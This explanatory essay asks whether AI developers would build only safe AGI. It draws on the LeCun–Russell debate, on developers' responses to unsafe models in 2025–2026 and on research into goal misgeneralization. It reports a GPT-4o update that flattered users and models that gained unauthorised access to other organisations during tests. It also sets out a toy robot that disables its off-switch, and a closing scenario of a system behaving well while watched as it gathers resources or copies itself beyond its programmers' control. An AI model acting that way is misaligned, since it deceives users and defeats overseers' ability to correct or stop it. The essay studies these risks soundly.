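# Whether AI developers would build only safe AGI, and how far the choice is theirs

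## What is the claim that developers will build only safe AGI, and what is the objection to it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build one, and some AI researchers fear that it could cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims its developers did not intend. A common reply, called the selection claim here, is that developers don't want to harm themselves, so they will reject designs that look dangerous and build safe ones instead. Critics answer that nothing in the way people develop AGI ensures that a safe design will be built before an unsafe one.

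"Safe" here means only that a system is not prone to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. A person who tells an obedient AGI to attack a power grid is misusing it, which is a separate problem.

### Terms

A single system that could take over the work of both an accountant and a research chemist would be a fair candidate for AGI, unlike a $30 gadget that beats its owner at chess. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, dislikes the term. He remarks in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that people use it to mean human-level AI, but that human intelligence is not general at all, since a $30 gadget can beat people at chess.

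A *design* is everything a developer decides about a system: its architecture (the structure of the model), its training data, its training method and how it runs. The design of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, included a neural network that proposed moves, another that judged positions, the games both networks learned from, and the search through possible continuations before each move.

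A *line of research* is a programme that pursues AGI by one family of methods. One such line is language models, which first learn to predict human-written text and then become useful through further training. LeCun works on another, world models, which predict how a scene will change after a given action. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says he wants such systems to be safe "by design" and not through later adjustment.

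*Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of data. Given the words "the kettle began to", a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training shifts those probabilities towards the word the writer used. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, and training adjusts it towards those that score a higher reward. A chess program, for example, gets a result only at the end of a game, and the algorithm then works backwards to estimate which moves contributed to it. Language models usually go through a simpler version after pretraining, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely.

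### The exchange of February 2023

In a discussion on 16 February 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, Vladimir Nesov said that standard machine-learning methods would probably be enough to make AGIs built from language models safe, at least in the sense that these AGIs would not cause human extinction. But Nesov thought that the first AGIs, or their successors, could build quite different kinds of AI systems, and that the danger from those systems (transitive risk) would remain. Safe first AGIs would lower the chance of extinction only if they set up reliable governance of that risk. Nesov saw no sign that they would be much better placed than people to hold back AGI research until someone had worked out how to make it safe, though their speed of thought might give them a chance.

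A commenter called Signer then spelled out the optimistic reasoning that would make the worry go away, without clearly endorsing it. Presumably people will build machine-learning AGI because it is safe, and that AGI will then decline to build an unsafe AGI of another type for the same reason people did. On this view, safety is so easy to achieve that each generation passes it on to the next.

Nesov replied that nothing in the structure of AGI development ensures that people will build the first AGI *because* it is safe. Language models are plausibly safe only because they imitate humans. They lead the field because imitation gives them human abilities that rival methods have to reinvent, not because they are safe. This advantage helps a system reach the human level but helps much less with going beyond it. Meanwhile, other lines of research were competing to reach AGI first, and Nesov saw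 no hope that they would be safe.

Nesov expected the winner to be fairly safe but denied that anybody was selecting it for safety. This objection is brief, and Nesov gave no evidence about how companies or laboratories choose their designs. A rebuttal has to identify a mechanism that selects for safety, and LeCun has said for years that the ordinary good sense of engineers is one.

### LeCun, Russell and Bengio

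LeCun put the claim most briefly at a press event in Paris in June 2023: "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, also reports his favourite comparison, which is that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe because nobody had invented one, yet turbojets later became extremely reliable. His view has hardly changed since. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, according to Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he professed "zero concerns" about human extinction that same month.

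LeCun argued the case at much greater length in September 2019, when he was chief AI scientist at Facebook. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American, where they argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. They wrote that animals evolved a survival instinct, but AI systems did not have to. LeCun posted the article on Facebook. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, objected in the comments, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, tried to mediate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to stay switched on and gain power, since both help it reach the goal.

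Russell's point was that a robot could resist being switched off without having any instinct to do so. In a toy decision problem, a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby may switch it off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the reward is 1 and the probability of a switch-off is *p*, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. The best policy is therefore to press the button, however small *p* is, even though nobody has programmed the robot with hatred or ambition.

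LeCun accepted the logic but denied its relevance, because a designer would add a term to the objective. In the toy problem, a penalty *k* for disabling a person reduces the value of pressing to 1 − *k*, so the robot leaves the button alone whenever *k* is larger than *p*. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards of this sort. He compared the concern to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but he saw no reason why anyone would leave out the brakes. If the safeguards failed, his fallbacks included adding new terms once trouble appeared and using a second, specialised AI against the first. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, also asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with human values, but she granted that alignment was still a research problem.

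Russell replied, "That's what we are doing, all the time," and gave the example of software that picks social media posts to maximise clicks. The penalty works in the coffee problem because everyone can see the button. In a more complex world, the designer has to think of every button in advance. Richard Mallah, who took Russell's side, said that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective. He added that people have strong economic incentives to commercialise AI before it is safe enough.

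LeCun then cited Facebook's own record as a success. He wrote that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before the debate. Russell took the same facts as proof of his case, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people and had discovered the mistake by running the system. LeCun considered this unremarkable, since side effects emerge in any technology and people then correct them.

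Both readings are fair. The episode is decent evidence that a developer will change a design after recognising its harm, but poor evidence that a developer will recognise the harm before release, which is what matters if the harm can't be undone. Bengio argued similarly near the end of the thread that as tools become more powerful, mistakes do more damage and leave less time to react.

LeCun makes two arguments that are easy to confuse. The *Scientific American* article mostly argues that the danger does not exist, because machines will lack the relevant drives. His remark about brakes suggests that the danger could exist but that people would design it out. Only the second argument is the selection claim. The same ambiguity came up in 2023, when LeCun wrote on Twitter that the worst that could happen was a failure to find a way to make such systems safe, in which case "we won't deploy them".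 A commenter on *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, a LessWrong post about his dispute there with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, distinguished "there is no threat" from "we will be able to see the threat and we will stop". The commenter wrote that the second framing makes it clearer that there is broad support for measuring the risk and for institutions that can slow development if the risk is large. The commenter thought the key disagreement was about how much warning there will be, and how reliably a company like Meta would stop if it found no good way to make AI safe.

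People who take the danger seriously have also held a version of the claim. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Russell advised, campaigns on risks from powerful technology. Its *AI FAQ* (2015) describes AI researchers as "generally very responsible people" and predicts that, if some designs turn out to be unsafe, researchers will want to know so that they can develop alternatives. But the same answer opens with "We don't yet know which AI architectures are safe", which leaves open whether researchers would know enough to do this. The institute has since lost much of its trust in researchers. Its *Our Position on AI* (2024) describes the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems) as "unsafe and unaccountable".

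### Five premises

LeCun's sentence from Paris is a good place to start taking the claim apart. "If you realize it's not safe" assumes that developers can tell. "You just don't build it" assumes that they would rather not, and that they have something else to build. And "you" covers every developer in the world at once. Add Signer's step about what the AGI itself goes on to build, and there are five premises:

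1. Will: developers want to avoid unsafe designs, and they act on it.
2. Knowledge: they can tell in time which designs are unsafe.
3. Freedom: the design is theirs to choose.
4. Coverage: all of this holds for whoever reaches AGI first.
5. Inheritance: the resulting AGI does not build unsafe successors.

Most of the public argument has been about whether developers want to build safe AGI. The optimists are strongest here, since hardly anyone thinks that AI researchers want a catastrophe. But developers also need to know which designs are safe. A careful developer who cannot tell a safe design from an unsafe one will build whichever looks better on other grounds, with a clear conscience. LeCun and Russell's real disagreement is about this knowledge. One reader of the 2019 thread, in *Debate between Yann Le Cunn, Stuart Russell and More*, took LeCun to believe in tinkering, with engineers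 fixing problems as they come up. Russell wanted a theory in place beforehand, so that the worst problems never come up. LeCun's approach suits turbojets, since engineers could test an engine, watch it fail and build a better one. The open question is whether developers could learn to make AGI safe in the same way.

A developer with good motives and good tests may still not be free to choose a safe design. As Mallah's remark about money suggests, a safer design might exist, but the company might be unable to afford to wait for it. Earlier choices, made for reasons unrelated to safety, might also have left the developer with only one practical design.

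The claim has to hold for every developer, and no single developer can ensure that. In December 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs consumer AI at Microsoft, promised that the company would not continue developing a system that could "run away from us". He said that this should be obvious to everybody, but in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) he also called it "kind of a novel position in the industry". If he is right about the industry, his pledge is reassuring about Microsoft but suggests that other developers may not share its position. A month earlier, Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) had listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese institutions among those with similar ambitions, and warned that Microsoft's approach might prove costlier or less efficient than one with fewer safeguards. Bengio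 raised the general worry in 2019, when he asked how anyone could guarantee, even if safe methods exist, that no single person would act stupidly or greedily and release a dangerous system.

Signer's second step, inheritance, does not follow from the other four steps, because a system can be harmless itself and still misjudge what it builds.

The five premises leave out one problem for the selection claim, because they cover only the first developer to build AGI. Even if all five held for that developer, a rival could finish an unsafe AGI a year later. Somebody would then have to stop the rival, which is roughly why Nesov put so much weight on governance.

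### What a failed premise does and does not show

The selection claim holds as a guarantee only if all five of its premises are true, so the objection needs only one of them to fail. Suppose the five together would be enough, and each has a 90% chance of holding if the ones before it hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 99% each, it is about 95%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but they show why a person can find each premise quite believable and still have no guarantee.

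The other 41% is the chance that the selection claim fails to protect anyone, not the chance of catastrophe. The total risk also depends on how likely catastrophe is when nobody has successfully selected for safety. If that chance is 5%, the total risk is about 2%. If it is 50%, the total is about 20%. The five premises don't determine this chance. A design that won for commercial reasons may be safe anyway, which is what Nesov thought about the first language-model AGIs. Or it may be unsafe in a way that people catch and repair, as LeCun expects.

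LeCun has used the same logic against his opponents. In a 2016 Facebook post, reproduced in Muehlhauser (2016), *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, he wrote that a robot takeover would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes" and no regard for safety. If so, the pessimists' argument is the one that needs every step to hold. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, replied that LeCun was picturing a malevolent machine, and that the real concern was harm as a by-product. He quoted Russell's point that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. People may care about one of those variables. The Future of Life Institute's FAQ gives an example that takes only a single omission,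 and not an especially stupid one. A system told to cut traffic congestion in San Francisco at all costs might close the bridges every morning from five to ten.

A closed bridge is far less serious than human extinction, though, and LeCun could fairly answer that somebody would reopen it. For one omission to cause a catastrophe, the system must also be powerful enough to do lasting damage and able to defeat people's attempts to correct it. How many things have to go wrong therefore depends on where development leads when nobody takes special care, which one commenter on the 2019 thread identified as the real disagreement. Both camps want safeguards, but they differ over whether development is dangerous by default, and so over whether engineers can work out the safeguards along the way, as they did with other technologies.

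That is a disagreement about probabilities, but the debaters mostly did not treat it as one. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that nobody in the thread realised they should be debating how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, given their beliefs about a system's environment and its likely objectives. Russell had shown that it is optimal in one toy problem, and Zador had answered that such cases are very rare. Neither had an estimate for the systems people would actually build.

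Bengio suggested at the time that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability that people can fix the alignment of AI with human values, while Russell was not willing to run the remaining risk. If so, the two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people is eight million expected deaths, so even someone who thinks that AGI will almost certainly be safe has reason not to rely on developers' good sense.

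## What have developers done when they judged a system unsafe?

A developer's will to avoid harm shows more clearly in how it acts when it thinks one of its own systems is dangerous than in anything it says about catastrophe in general. OpenAI and Anthropic have each been in that position several times since 2025, and both have published accounts of what they did.

A developer makes at least four decisions about a system: whether to train it, use it inside the company, release it, and withdraw it after release. LeCun treats these as one decision when he says "you just don't build it." A company can easily decide them differently, for example by keeping a model from the public while its own engineers use it all day.

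Keeping a model from the public removes most of the risk of misuse, as long as nobody steals it. But the risk that a model will pursue unintended aims begins as soon as it can act on real computers, which may be before release, during training or testing. The selection claim is about unintended aims, so a decision to hold back a release supports it less than a decision not to train or use the model would.

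### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

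The events before the launch are more informative than the quick withdrawal. OpenAI had added a reward signal to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early view was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update's results on standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nothing in the launch process measured it.

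Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update that had scored well, and it launched the update. It later described the launch as "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over behavioural problems, even when the measurements look good.

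Nobody at OpenAI seems to have knowingly released a harmful model, so the episode gives little reason to doubt the company's motives. It does show that a developer can override a weak warning when the numbers are encouraging. Withdrawal was also about as easy as it could be, because the harm appeared within days and the old version was ready to restore. Withdrawing a system would help less if it had already done permanent damage or if its faults had stayed hidden for a year.

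### Restricted release

The best-known case of a developer holding back a release is Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic finished in 2026. In the model's system card, a document that reports test results, Anthropic wrote that a large increase in capabilities had led the company "not to make it generally available". It gave access only to a limited set of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's makers, some of them in critical infrastructure. Attackers could have used the model to look for the same flaws, so it made sense to let defenders use it first.

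Anthropic gave up revenue by restricting Mythos Preview, since it turned away everyone else who would have paid for its best model. It still charged participants $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens, though it also committed $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company later developed its Fable models so that it could release capabilities of this level more broadly. The capability did reach the public, but holding Mythos Preview back gave people time to prepare for it.

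OpenAI also slowed the release of a model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the level at which its own safety policy required it to slow down. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach that level, but it still announced a broad release. Only trusted testers would get the strongest cyber capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

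In both cases a company recognised a danger and changed its plans, as the premise of will predicts. But the danger was mainly misuse, and both companies dealt with it by choosing who could use the model and for what. Neither company concluded that it should not have trained its model.

A developer may use a model heavily inside the company without releasing it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models that described an unreleased "Model 2", somewhat more capable than its strongest released model, Mythos 5. The company had no plans to release Model 2, but staff used both models "heavily" for coding, for longer tasks that the models carry out as agents, and for generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never means to release,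 so this case should not be counted as restraint. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists among the report's contents an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

### Pauses in training

Decisions about training come closest to what LeCun had in mind. Until the summer of 2026, there were almost no public records of a large developer stopping training for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test several of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Within two weeks, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests.

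OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained smaller models and gathered evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The company said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach, and also pointed to Astra's cyber capabilities.

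Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also suspended the riskier reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks). Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September, according to Axios's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that the company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April and cut most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

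These pauses are evidence that developers are willing to slow down, since they interrupted training at companies that were competing hard and reportedly preparing to go public. But they were partial, and they came after models had broken into other people's computers. Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed them but asked for the next one to come "before there's any absurd loss of control events". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down", and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

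Both companies named their reinforcement-learning environments as one source of the trouble, but both kept using reinforcement learning. They repaired a design they were already committed to, so the summer's events support LeCun's confidence that designs can be repaired more than the idea that safety decides what gets built.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, which he runs, was taking further voluntary steps on safety. The company had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, so it put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

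He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose about half its lead in that time. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had moved earlier. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. This is one of the few limits any developer has announced on its internal use of its own models.

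Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, but investors may not have seen the delay as much of a loss. If they were right, the delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic is willing to hold back an unsafe system, because restraint tests a developer's motives only when the developer gives something up.

### Promises about danger thresholds

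Because a company that restrains itself today may not do so next year, several developers have written down in advance what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, of September 2023, was the strictest. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* made a promise close to the selection claim, describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

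Anthropic gave up the promise on 24 February 2026. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. It recommends, for example, that a developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic hopes to meet such standards but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". What it does commit to depends on its competitors:

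| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' reduction of risk, and delay as long as that takes |
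| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" here refers to a threshold for models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The table has no row for a close competitor with weak safeguards, the situation in which a careful developer would feel the most pressure to continue. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the commitments do not cover, which it made explicit in an April revision.

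Anthropic reasons that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. One executive told *Time*, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

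According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and many now expected it to do nothing that would much interfere with its business plans. Anthropic's defenders could point out that earlier versions of the policy had always allowed it to revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The November delay is also some evidence against the critics' forecast, because Amodei presented it as voluntary.

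The revision is weak evidence of bad motives. If Anthropic is right that stopping alone would make the world less safe, a developer who cared only about safety would have dropped the promise too. But the revision is strong evidence that good motives don't reliably lead to the conduct that the selection claim predicts. The policy even allows the company to go ahead when the absolute risk is high. Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the danger that other developers' systems already create, which it calls a marginal risk analysis. The policy places two useful checks on a decision to proceed. If the marginal risk argument plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report containing it. Anthropic must also say openly when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk.

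OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing development at the "Critical" threshold, and in August 2026 it paused parts of that work over Astra. Fortune (2025) reported that, after an April 2025 update to the framework, OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it would publicly acknowledge any such change to its rules. The rules may soon change again, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting them, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

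Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. Under the February 2025 version, if a model had reached such a level, the company would make it generally available only after a governance body had accepted a written case for its safety. That version stated that adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Semafor also reports that the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has suggested, as Amodei has, that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

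So all three companies, which have the most serious policies, have kept some freedom to relax their safeguards if others do not match them. An assessment that Axios covered found a wide gap between these three and other developers. At the time, xAI and Meta had frameworks without commitments to safety monitoring, and the Chinese developers in the comparison, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, had published no framework.

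### Employees' accounts

Companies' statements about their own restraint are biased, but their staff can offer a partial check. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) is based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed anyone could release the strongest models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Another option under debate was to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

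OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson went further and said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." According to the spokesperson, the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

Two dozen anonymous sources cannot establish how widespread a view is, and alarmed people have more reason to talk to a reporter. Even so, nobody in the report describes a company releasing a model that its staff had judged too dangerous. The sources describe companies that kept training until they had models they did not know how to release. Employees with direct knowledge told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, but the executives had not yet made that decision.

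Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). In November he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day the company went public. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October, and he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026).

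Resignations show that informed people disagree with their employers, but they don't settle who is right. In Fortune's (2026) coverage of Coxon's departure, a researcher named Marks said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If he is right, we can't tell from a developer's sincere worry whether it will stop building.

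### Restraint or continued building

These cases can be read as evidence that developers act on dangers they recognise. OpenAI withdrew a flattering model within days, Anthropic limited access to its best model to a small group of partners, and both companies interrupted training after their models misbehaved. A critic could reply that developers hold back releases but keep building. Gizmodo accused the labs of professing support for a coordinated slowdown while continuing to train and deploy new models.

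Most of the facts fit both accounts, because the optimist is describing how companies treat a particular fault and the pessimist is describing what happens to the whole programme. They would predict different things only if a developer found a serious danger that it had no idea how to fix. So far, developers have been able to fix the problem in each publicly known case within days, weeks or months, by restoring an older version, adding a safeguard or securing a test environment. The models that Mills describes may be the first test of the two accounts, if the employees who doubt that anyone can fix them are right.

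Amodei considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and partly because he believes that people can build AI safely. If Anthropic came to believe that they can't, he writes, "we would stop". This is a sincere-sounding version of LeCun's promise, but it sets a very high bar for stopping, because someone can think that a particular model is unsafe, and that the next three will be too, and still believe that safe AI is possible in principle.

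The optimistic reading is therefore right that these two developers act on a danger they have recognised when the remedy means a delay of weeks or the loss of some customers. That is a narrower claim than that they would build only safe AGI. Neither is publicly known to have abandoned a line of research because it looked unsafe, and both have written policies that allow them to continue if a rival does.

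### What outsiders cannot see

The public record is also skewed, because companies have good reasons to announce that they held something back and few to announce that they had doubts and went ahead. Outsiders learned that testers had been uneasy about GPT-4o because the launch went wrong in public and OpenAI chose to explain why. They cannot count the launches where similar doubts proved unfounded, or where managers overruled them and avoided trouble by luck.

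Developers can also hold back without the public knowing. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Five days later, Axios ran the headline *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By then, Anthropic had probably already suspended its riskier training environments, but it did not disclose this until 1 September.

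Delays are also hard to judge from outside because only the company knows when it would otherwise have started. Anthropic will begin pretraining six weeks later than it would have, but only Anthropic knows the original date. Outsiders also can't tell how much other work continued in the meantime, since a company can go on improving its existing models while it waits to start a new one.

Anthropic's risk reports give the public more information than most developers provide, but they have gaps. The company may redact material to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or privacy, or keep dangerous information from spreading. It must acknowledge each redaction, and at least 200 employees see the full text. Its policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers could not assess its conclusions, or when the Long-Term Benefit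 Trust asks for a review.

Anthropic announced that, after the July incidents, it gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Both arrangements are voluntary, and METR's initial agreement ran for eight weeks unless both sides chose to extend it.

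## Can a developer tell which designs are safe before relying on them?

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update before finding out that the update flattered people, and it didn't know its models would break into Hugging Face until they had done it. To choose a safe design, a developer has to know beforehand how a model will behave, which is hard to learn from the design.

An engineer can work out much of a bridge's strength from the drawings, because they specify the parts that carry the load. But the developers of a neural network choose its size, its training data and the reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the billions of numbers inside it. Any aims the finished system has result from this process, so the developers have to discover them, mostly by watching what the system does.

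### Learning the wrong aim from the right reward

A system can get a perfect score in training even if it has learned an aim its developers did not intend, as long as that aim and the intended one lead to the same behaviour there. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studied it in simple games. One of its examples, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) retells, involves only keys and boxes.

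An agent earns a reward for each box it opens, and each box takes one key. During training, boxes always outnumber keys, so the number of keys limits how many boxes the agent can open. With ten boxes and three keys, for example, it can open at most three boxes, so it should pick up every key it can find. An agent that aims to open boxes therefore scores the same as one that aims to gather keys and opens boxes along the way, so the reward, though correct, can't favour one aim over the other.

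The researchers then provided more keys than boxes. With ten keys and three boxes, three keys are enough, but the trained agent kept collecting keys it didn't need.

The agent was still good at collecting keys, so its failure differed from ordinary incompetence in a new situation. A competent system with the wrong aim can bring about a much worse outcome than an incompetent one, which usually fails visibly and achieves little. Better planning doesn't necessarily help, since it can make the system pursue the wrong aim more effectively.

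*CoinRun* (2023) formally defines goal misgeneralization using the reward the developers intend, *R*, and some other reward, *R′*. It occurs if the agent acts as a maximiser of *R′* both in training and in new environments, but this looks like maximising *R* only in training. Developers can't detect the difference by watching the agent in its training environments. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), the problem arises only if training is not varied enough, or if something correlated with the intended goal in training is no longer correlated with it later.

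A developer can easily fix the key collector by adding training levels with spare keys, but somebody has to think of doing so. An AI system that runs part of a company will meet far more kinds of situation than a game contains. A developer can't safely rehearse some of them, such as the first time a system really could take control of the computers it runs on.

This weakens LeCun's proposed fix for Russell's coffee robot, a penalty for disabling people. The penalty corrects the objective, but the robot may learn a different goal from it, such as avoiding that particular button. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea from reinforcement learning to any kind of machine learning, and argues that correct specifications are not enough for correct goals.

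### Repeated refinement, and Byrnes's reply

LeCun would say that nobody needs to work out on paper which designs are safe, because people can refine AI version by version, as they did turbojets. He doesn't think it will be easy. Mistakes may hurt some people, as mistakes with cars and aeroplanes have, but he doesn't believe they will wipe out humanity. He also thinks it is far too early to call the problem unsolvable when nobody has a credible design for human-level AI.

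Refinement works when engineers notice failures and survive them, and when the repairs carry over to the next version. AI developers have some advantages over jet engineers here. They can run the same model thousands of times in a simulation, or return it to the moment before a mistake and change one fact. Many models also write out their reasoning in ordinary language.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement-learning agents, accepts that refinement works for now. He set out his objection in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to the reinforcement-learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton. They had proposed that future agents would learn mainly from their own experience, with users' feedback adjusting the reward to correct any misalignment.

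Byrnes calls the existing method "the usual agent debugging loop". A developer trains an agent and sees what it does. If the agent does the wrong thing, the developer switches it off, changes the reward or the training environment, and tries again. In the game Coast Runners, for example, a boat scored points by spinning in circles instead of following the course. To fix this, a developer could add a reward for passing waypoints or remove the blocks that gave the boat points.

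Byrnes argues that the loop stops working when a system plans well enough to allow for things that might go wrong. A person who suspects that the cafeteria will be closed, for example, packs a lunch. If a system has an unintended aim, and its programmers would switch it off or edit it if they found out, their intervention is another obstacle to plan around. The system could behave well while they are watching, and meanwhile gather resources or copy itself to a computer they don't control. The programmers would see more and more impressive products, and earn more money, until the system no longer needed their approval.

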